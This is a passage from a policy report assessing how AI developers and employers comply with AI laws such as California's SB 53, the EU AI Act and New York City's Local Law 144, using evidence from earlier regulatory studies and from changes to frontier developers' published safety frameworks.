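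Shimshack and Ward found no sign that fear of fines led mills to report lower discharges without reducing them. The mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was there, and employees who falsified a report risked prison. A more serious concern than false reporting is that only eight of the 23 regulators imposed any fines, so the result depends on a small number of fines.

Modest fines worked, which is encouraging for California. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more, so the frequency of fines may have mattered more than their size. But a mill probably gains little by exceeding its limit for a month. An AI developer eager to release a model could find that a $1 million fine costs less than complying, even if the fine shows that California enforces its law.

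Publicizing one company's violations can influence other companies, and it takes OSHA fewer resources than inspecting them. In 2009, OSHA began to issue press releases about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *'Regulation by Shaming'*, 2020). Whether a fine fell just above or below $40,000 was largely a matter of chance, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other facilities. Those facilities complied better and had fewer injuries, and OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

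The employers seem to have wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Weaker unions and struggling local news outlets might therefore reduce the effect, according to an article by the American Economic Association.

This is compatible with the evidence from the paper mills, where sanctions without money achieved nothing. OSHA's press releases announced substantial fines, while the orders to the mills involved no money and probably little publicity. A private warning from the AI Office would resemble those orders, since other developers would learn nothing from it. If the Office published each sanction and the conduct that led to it, other developers could tell which shortcuts had become risky. Publicity might work especially well on frontier developers, because their researchers can easily find work elsewhere, though nobody has tested this.

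### A reporting deadline without fines

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the main data. Congress passed the law in 2007, but regulators took another decade to clarify which trials it covered. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials they could identify with results due by 16 September 2019.

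Sponsors had reported 40.9% of the trials on time and another 22.9% late, and 1,523 trials still had no results. The proportion reported on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no record that it had imposed any. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance without legal action.

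The law may still have had some effect. Submissions rose sharply as the deadline approached, especially from companies, which suggests that some sponsors tried to meet it even though nobody was fining those who reported late. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many sponsors would have reported without a law. Earlier studies found lower reporting rates but included trials that the law did not cover. DeVito and colleagues believe that fines would raise compliance. They did not test this, but the evidence from the paper mills supports it.

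After adjustment for the type of trial and other differences, industry sponsors' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of sponsors outside both industry and the US government, such as universities. For example, if a university had a 30% chance of reporting a trial on time, a company with a similar trial would have a 57% chance. US government sponsors had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%. Experience made an even larger difference. The odds for sponsors with the most registered trials were about twelve times those for sponsors with the fewest.

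Large sponsors are more likely to employ people whose job is to file trial results. A small university team that misses a deadline may be constrained, because it lacks such staff, or complacent, because it forgot. These two cases look the same in the registry. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Companies may miss fewer deadlines by accident, so more of their missing results would reflect a decision not to report.

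Large frontier developers resemble the sponsors that reported best, and most of them should be able to meet a deadline if they want to. Smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 covers but does not penalise, are more like the small sponsors. A reminder and a simple form might improve their compliance more than a higher maximum fine would.

The clinical trial evidence applies better to transparency reports than to incident reports. Sponsors have to register trials in advance, so anyone can work out which results are overdue, and DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that lists them. An AI model's release is usually public too, so outsiders can notice a missing transparency report. Incidents can't be registered in advance, so if a developer misses California's 15-day deadline for reporting one, outsiders may not find out unless an employee speaks up or an inspector examines the company's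 records.

### A voluntary code for the chemical industry

In 1989, the main American chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. The public had lost confidence in the industry, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had expelled no members for failing to comply.

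*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It compared plants of similar size in the same line of business, using their mandatory reports of toxic emissions and weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was. In 1990, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, polluted more than expected for their size and sector. Afterwards, they improved no faster than non-members.

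Some of King and Lenox's analyses suggest that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not significant once they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study measured only toxic emissions, so the programme could have prevented accidents or made transport safer without affecting the results. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

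Total toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have credited the programme with a large reduction that it would have made without joining. The same problem arises when AI developers sign a pledge and then publish more safety tests, because their rivals may be publishing more tests too.

Responsible Care offered workshops, shared methods and pressure from other companies, which should have helped complacent and constrained firms. King and Lenox argue that opportunism outweighed these benefits because firms could use membership to protect their reputations without doing the work. They contrast the programme with a similar body in the nuclear power industry that was backed by a government regulator. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that more successful programmes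 often use third parties to check compliance.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with mandatory third-party verification. The emissions data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the revised programme worked better.

In AI, the Seoul commitments most closely resemble the original Responsible Care. The EU's Code of Practice and the frameworks under SB 53 are more like the nuclear example, since both have a public enforcer. The chemical industry's experience therefore gives reason to doubt voluntary pledges, but not necessarily legal rules that leave the details to companies.

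### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution, which gave the auditors a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested a different arrangement.

When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. An experiment removed the plants' control over choosing and paying auditors and gave the auditors incentives to report accurately. The auditors became more truthful, and far fewer plants falsely appeared to comply. The plants then reduced their pollution.

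Since emissions fell, at least some of the plants could evidently afford to pollute less but had not done so while a favourable audit was available, which makes them look like calculating companies. If all of them had been unable to reduce their emissions, or determined not to, more honest audits would only have revealed more violations. However, the reform changed several parts of the audit market at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed to the improvement.

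The Gujarat experiment suggests that, for AI laws, auditors' independence matters as much as the duty to have an audit. Illinois could assign auditors to developers and pay them from a common fund that all large developers pay into. It could also have a second team repeat some of the checks. Otherwise, auditors may learn that strict reports lead to fewer contracts, as Gujarat's auditors probably did.

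Auditor independence would be harder to arrange for AI than for pollution. An auditor with five possible clients could lose a fifth of its market by offending one. Few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model, and some of those who do may have worked for one developer or hope to work for another. Assigning auditors at random helps only if enough qualified auditors have no such ties.

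### Where AI differs from these industries

The researchers in these studies could count injuries, measure pollutants or check whether a sponsor had posted its results, but AI safety has no agreed measure like these. The number of published frameworks measures only formal compliance. A year without a catastrophe would be little evidence that a developer had become safer, because the laws aim to prevent events that may never have happened before. King and Lenox could detect the failure of Responsible Care only because the chemical industry had to publish unusually detailed data, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

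There are so few frontier developers that effects of this size would be nearly impossible to detect. Even with 818 workplaces, Levine and colleagues estimated a 9.4% reduction in injuries with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. The small number does help a regulator, because every developer will hear about the first fine, and the effect on other companies could be even stronger than among the paper mills. But each company may expect the regulator to treat it as a special case, particularly if its models are important to the economy or the military.

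AI models also change much faster than paper mills. On average, more than five months passed between a mill's violation and the fine. An AI developer may have replaced a model by then, so a sanction could still improve the next release but would come too late to affect how people had used the old one. Company-wide duties, such as keeping test records and maintaining an incident procedure, suit slow enforcement better because they still apply when the model changes.

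## Safety documents of frontier developers before and after the laws

Frontier developers published safety plans and test results before any law required them to, so their earlier documents are a baseline for judging the laws' effects. The baseline period has no exact end date, because companies that published documents in autumn 2025 may already have been responding to the European duties or preparing for California's SB 53.

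### Promises before the laws

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight promises about AI safety to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights and report publicly on capabilities and risks. There was no penalty for breaking the promises, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

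Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that the new laws are most likely to cover had therefore already disclosed the most.

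A company could score low without breaking a promise, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work kept private and only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them barely develop their own models, and others may have kept their security measures secret for good reason. High scores could mislead too, since the eight companies that made no audio or image models could meet the promise to label such content without doing anything.

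Every company reported what its models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government. A law is likely to increase this sharing more than capability reporting, because companies already have a commercial reason to report capabilities, which is that doing so advertises their models.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next international summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of these frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and the start-up Magic and the South Korean company Naver followed within about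 two months. The other seven frameworks appeared within a week of the Paris summit, between 3 and 17 February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft.

A deadline with no fine was enough to get seven developers to publish frameworks in two weeks. Complacent developers would be expected to act this way once they notice a duty, though some of the seven may have calculated that missing the deadline would embarrass them. Either way, a framework published in February 2025 is weak evidence that the company would have needed a law to publish one.

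### Developers that had published little

Eight signatories still had no framework at the end of 2025, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai. Other developers had frameworks that experts considered poor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in December 2025. An expert panel graded eight companies for the index, using evidence up to 8 November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for their safety frameworks. Meta and xAI received a D+ and Z.ai a D-, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failed.

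Meta and xAI are the most useful cases for judging the laws because both had thin frameworks, are large enough to pay for better ones, and have customers in Europe and California. Companies without any framework had more room to improve, but the Chinese ones are mainly subject to their own government's rules. Mistral is harder to assess because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice and may have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework.

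Published documents do not explain why a company disclosed so little. A Stanford-led project provides some clues because its researchers ask companies directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, risk tests and security measures. For the previous edition, 14 companies agreed to requests for reports, although they faced no penalty for refusing, and those reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

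The second time, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report. One that declined said its team was too busy, which could mean that it was constrained or that transparency was a low priority. Another argued that this kind of transparency did not suit companies selling to businesses, which is closer to a committed refusal. A third did not consider itself an AI developer. Such explanations are easy to give, but they suggest that companies can lack the same document for quite different reasons.

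Many of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored still disclosed more when asked directly. After seeing their draft scores, companies corrected or added information on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, the subject on which most White House signatories had scored zero. Wan and colleagues attribute some of these new disclosures to the index itself.

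The average score nevertheless fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Most of that fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. If voluntary disclosure was already declining, a before-and-after comparison would not show the effect of a law that kept disclosure level.

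### Signing the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that did not. The Code cannot be the main explanation for this gap, because companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, before the final Code existed. Wan and colleagues believe that the Code had not influenced the transparency they measured. More plausibly, companies that were already more open were also more willing to sign.

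The companies that had signed also differ in other ways from those that had not. All the signers were based in Europe or the United States. Much of the gap came from disclosures about how customers may use a model and what happens after release, and large companies with legal departments tend to already have written policies on these matters.

The gap also depends heavily on individual companies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of signing. IBM, a signatory, scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. The signatories' lead shrinks to about four points without IBM and grows to about 19 without AI21 Labs, the only high scorer among the five non-signatories.

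Wan and colleagues found one sign that the Code had changed what a company wrote. In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, and the Code lists manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. Google might have added it anyway, but the match in wording and timing makes some influence likely. One of the index's leaders helped write the Code, which gives him inside knowledge of it and an interest in its success.

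Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition on the project's website, dates from December 2025, so it cannot show how companies responded once the EU could impose fines. New scores could show whether signatories and non-signatories have since diverged.

### Weaker promises to pause

While developers' frameworks grew longer, several developers weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's changes are the best documented. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. In the October 2024 version, the company instead promised to "act promptly" to reduce the risk until the required safeguards were in place, and it could use interim measures if two executives approved them.

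Anthropic's policy kept some duty to pause training until 24 February 2026, when the company published version 3.0. Under the previous version, the company would pause if a model in training reached a certain capability level before adequate security was in place. Under the new one, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic said it wanted commitments it could realistically keep by itself, and that some risks required action by the whole industry.

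According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided promises to pause. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", although the mitigations must reduce the risk to a moderate level.

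Competition fits the dates of this retreat better than the laws do. OpenAI changed its framework five months before the governor signed California's law, and Anthropic had started to soften its own promise in 2024. The companies also give competition as the reason in their new clauses, which tie a company's caution to what its rivals do. The laws might still have encouraged the retreat, since Anthropic published version 3.0 less than eight weeks after California's law made such promises binding.

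Developers with these clauses resemble the one in the earlier model that complies only if its rivals must comply too. A law could help such a developer by binding everyone to the same safeguard, but the present laws do not do this for pauses. California requires each large developer to follow its own framework, so Anthropic gains no assurance that OpenAI will stop in the same situation. A developer can also remove a promise and still comply fully with the disclosure duty, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

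### How developers report changes to their frameworks

A developer's justification for revising its framework is useful only if it tells readers what changed. Anthropic prominently announced the end of its pause commitment, but the same revision contained dozens of other changes. Zhu used frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one to study how many of the changes in such revisions a reader would learn about from the company's own explanation.

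Seven of the twelve developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones. A commitment is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. Zhu checked whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment from the older version, or moved it to another document.

A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Mere rewording did not count. Zhu then read only the company's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, and placed each material change in one of three groups:

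- **Announced:** a reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's list of changes, for example, stated that it had replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced:** the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what had happened to it. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates, and its announcement said only that it had sharpened its definitions.
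- **Silent:** the account did not mention the change even in general terms. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version left outside testing to its discretion, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

The strict silent revision rate counts both partially announced and silent changes:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

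Companies made 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed. They announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and unmentioned changes, is 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only unmentioned changes, is 30%.

Long explanations did not improve disclosure much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet it did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. One undisclosed change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to disclose more, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve most of the problem. Anthropic has published such copies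 for five smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This share includes changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, but leaving them out lowers it only to 70%. More importantly, the 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. But a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one, since a promise to hold regular meetings is worth less than a promise not to release a dangerous model.

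Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies usually gave some hint that a type of commitment had changed, but they were more likely to leave out the direction when the change was a weakening.

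California's requirement to justify changes took effect on 1 January 2026, so Zhu split the revisions at that date. The table's change counts are sums of Zhu's figures for individual revisions. The percentages cover only revisions that came with an account of the changes.

| | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revisions compared | 6 | 6 |
| Commitments weakened, removed or relocated | 113 | 117 |
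| Commitments strengthened | 31 | 45 |
| Commitments added | 52 | 121 |
| Revisions with an account | 3 | 5 |
| Silent changes, strict reading | 60% | 67% |
| Silent changes, lenient reading | 23% | 35% |

The two columns contain different companies, so the rise in silence does not show that the law made companies more secretive. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the second set of percentages, and Naver's models may fall below California's threshold. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind explained a revision in both periods. On the strict reading, Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined share barely changed, from 61% to 63%. There is no sign that the duty to give reasons made revisions easier to follow, but with so few revisions, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

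The number of new commitments more than doubled, from 52 to 121 in the 2026 revisions, which is more favorable evidence for the laws. However, Meta accounts for 57 of the 121. Without Meta, the 2026 revisions added 64, not many more than the earlier 52. The count for Naver is also too high, because only a summary of its first framework is public.

xAI is missing from the percentages because it gave no account of any of its four revisions. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Half of those changes came in June 2026, six months after California began to require a justification. Whether xAI owed the public one depends on what counts as a "material modification", a term that the law does not define.

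The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass, and additional runs and versions of Claude repeated the coding as a check. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, and Anthropic is one of the companies studied. When judging whether a company had announced a change, two of the checking models agreed with Zhu too rarely to meet researchers' usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

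The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text, and it fell to 49% when the unit was a whole section of a framework rather than a single commitment. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody knows whether two-thirds is unusually high. Companies that signed the EU's Code are also silent only towards the public, because they must send each new version to the AI Office within five business days, and officials there can compare it with the previous one.

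### Longer frameworks and the testing behind them

The laws almost certainly prompted some of the new documents, judging by their dates. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, with a section that follows SB 53 almost word for word. xAI published a new framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

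SB 53 probably led to at least some additional formal compliance. Anthropic would have had a safety policy without the law, but it is unlikely to have written a second document in the statute's language. A legal minimum can also give a company a respectable reason to lower its voluntary standards, as seems to have happened at Microsoft. The company used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. It said it did this to align with regulatory obligations, and the EU's Code requires a review every twelve months.

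xAI's framework became less precise between December 2025 and June 2026. The December version set a limit on how often its model could lie in a test called MASK, at less than half the time. The June version replaced this with a general promise to judge whether each "systemic risk" was acceptable, which is the AI Act's term. The limit was lax, but outsiders could at least have checked it. The new wording resembles the law more closely and gives them less to check.

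The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade safety frameworks separately from risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies have carried out, so the grades can be used to compare documents with testing. Each cell below gives the December 2025 grade, followed by the July 2026 grade.

| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ → B- | B → C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ → C+ | B → C+ |
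| Google DeepMind | C+ → C | C+ → C+ |
| Meta | D+ → C- | D → D+ |
| xAI | D+ → D | D → D- |
| Z.ai | D- → D- | D+ → F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F → D- | D → F |
| DeepSeek | F → F | D → F |

Framework grades rose for three companies and fell for two, while six of the eight companies received a lower grade for risk assessment. Most changes are a single step, which may mean little. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined between the editions, and the reviewers may have expected more as the models became more dangerous. Alibaba's framework grade rose even though the company still had no published framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for having safety teams. But if the laws had quickly led to much better testing, the risk assessment grades should be better.

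Meta is the only company whose grade rose in both columns. Its new framework describes threats in more detail, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta ran more internal and external tests. These changes are the best evidence in these documents of substantive change at a developer that had previously done little. Meta improved despite having refused to sign the EU's Code, which shows that a company that refuses to sign will not necessarily resist every requirement.

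Meta's improvement may have causes other than the law. Wan and colleagues list Meta among the companies that had reorganised dramatically, and new managers could have changed its approach to safety. Meta also answered the institute's survey for the 2026 edition after not answering in 2025, so reviewers had more information about it. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grades fell. Some of the apparent change at both companies could therefore be a change in what they told the institute.

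Meta and xAI faced much the same legal deadlines from a similar starting point. The laws led both companies to publish a safety document, but what else each one did depended on the company. Meta added 57 commitments and did more testing. xAI met the January deadline with a new document, but reviewers found large gaps in its tests and no procedure for deciding whether to release a model after a dangerous test result.

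Even the leading developers did not do some of the hardest safety work. In both editions, reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm. They found no company with a fully independent review of its safety tests in 2025, and only rare exceptions in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. Most of this work is expensive or awkward for a company, and California's law does not require outside testing.

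A developer can improve its safety framework without being open about its models. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose changes to a model after its release, and the average score was 44% of the maximum. Meta, whose framework had grown the most, scored lowest. A report published at release can become outdated within weeks if the company changes the model without saying so.

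The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts wrote early in the year, said it was too early to tell how well the new rules were working. That is still a fair judgement of substantive compliance. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest grades on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could impose fines, the heaviest penalty in any of these laws. The grades therefore cannot show how developers behave once they can be fined.

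## Compliance among small developers and employers

The laws on frontier models apply to only a handful of companies, but other AI rules cover thousands of small developers and ordinary employers. Researchers can count compliance in groups that large, though the counts are hard to interpret because nobody has a list of who has to comply.

The EU's AI Act has lighter duties for general-purpose models below the threshold for systemic risk. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to write technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is free and open source, the developer owes only the copyright policy and the summary. Since August 2026, people must also be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot.

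### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Many small developers publish their work on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examines how they were responding to the EU AI Act by searching the site for explicit references to it. The search covered public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A repository holds a model, a dataset or a small application, and usually has a card, a page where the owner describes the contents. The search included about 4.2 million cards, a million discussion threads and more than 70 million commits (changes to a repository, each with a short note from the developer).

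The researchers searched the cards for "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", "AIA" and the regulation's number, 2024/1689. They found matches in 2,000 cards. Two coders read every match and independently assigned it to one of six categories, such as a statement about compliance, a claim that the Act does not apply, or a false match. The coders agreed on 95% of the cards and settled the rest by discussion. Most false matches came from "AIA", which is the international language code for Arosi, spoken in the Solomon Islands.

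A relevant mention of the Act appeared in 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of the total. The share was slightly higher among model cards alone, at about 0.05%. Only 41 discussions and 132 commits mentioned the Act.

About 81% of the 1,394 cards contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually no longer than a paragraph. Some owners asserted that their model complied, while others told European users that the Act applied to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that these statements focused more on who was responsible than on how anyone had complied. Most of the other cards described things like chatbots that answer questions about the Act, or tools for checking whether a model complies, rather than the owner's own duties.

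The search found the regulation's number in 470 model cards but in only 30 cards for datasets and applications. The researchers did not check whether one organisation had pasted the same paragraph into many repositories, so fewer developers may have thought about the law than the number of cards suggests. Such copying could also explain why most of the matches were in model cards.

### Why a missing mention proves little

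A developer who never mentions the Act may have no duty under it. Many repositories contain a narrow model, such as a spam filter, rather than a general-purpose one. Developers of older general-purpose models still have until August 2027 to comply. Others may have complied without naming the Act, by posting a summary of their training data using the EU's template. The study also left out model cards in languages other than English and repositories that users need permission to open.

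Some developers may be relying on the exemption for open models, which removes most of the paperwork. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and the developer must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Uploading it to Hugging Face is not enough. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of the models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. In their own data, a third of the models had no model card. Some owners who believe they are exempt are therefore probably mistaken, but these figures do not show how many, because they include models whose owners had no duties to begin with.

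A more informative study would check clearly general-purpose models released since August 2025 for a copyright policy and a data summary, and repeat the check over time. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected data at only one point in time, so they could not measure whether developers' documentation improved after the duties began or after fines became possible.

### Misreadings, disclaimers and withdrawals

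The few developers who mentioned the Act help distinguish types of non-complier, because they at least knew about it. In nine cards, developers claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training had used fewer than 10²³ operations, and treated that figure as the Act's own threshold. The figure comes from non-binding European Commission guidelines and does not appear in the Act's definition. Even if the owner was right about the model, how somebody used it could still create other duties.

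This owner looked for the rule and tried to apply it, so they do not seem complacent, and they show no sign of objecting to the law. They lacked legal knowledge, which makes them a mildly constrained developer. A quick answer from an official would do more for their compliance than a larger fine.

Disclaimers are harder to classify. In one card, the developer stated that anyone who uses the model in Europe accepts that European rules, including the AI Act, apply. That may well be true, but telling users about their duties does not fulfil the developer's own. Readers cannot tell from such a disclaimer whether the developer has done all the required work, believes there is none to do, or hopes the disclaimer will be enough.

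A developer can also respond by withdrawing a model. In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said they had retired both to tidy up their range of models and to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The law probably influenced the decision, but the models may have been close to retirement anyway.

Even a developer that supports the law might retire an old model if documenting it would cost more than the model still earns, and spend the time on newer models. The effect on safety is uncertain, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them without the owner's support. Large companies sometimes hold back new models instead. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty.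 Both practices can make a compliance rate look better than it is, since a model that is not on the market cannot count as non-compliant.

Other Hugging Face users did little to expose violations. Of the 41 discussions, 15 alleged that somebody had broken the Act, but one user opened ten of those 15, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of them. Without an active regulator, small developers therefore face little pressure from complaints.

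### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City also relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

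The law places these duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from software companies. It requires nothing of those companies, which have the models and the training data. It also does not ban biased tools. An employer that publishes a result showing severe bias has still complied, so full compliance could leave hiring unchanged.

Employers also have great freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, notes that an employer can properly consider itself exempt if it ensures that human managers play the predominant role in its decisions.

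In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

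That rate may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers sampled from a list to which they had added employers whose audits they already knew about. It is also not a compliance rate, since nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were using a tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. They give seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing, and the table matches these reasons with the types of non-complier.

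| Reason for finding nothing | Type of employer |
| --- | --- |
| It uses no automated hiring tool | Not covered |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Unaware, perhaps complacent |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Exempt, or avoiding the law |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Constrained |
| It has an audit but considers publication too risky | Calculating |
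| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | Compliant with the notice duty |
| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Formally compliant at best |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is another form of withdrawal, and it changed the company's behaviour more than posting an audit would have. The others may have been exempt all along, changed their procedures to stay outside the law, or been wrong about whether it applied.

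There is some evidence that employers withheld bad results. Auditors report an *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

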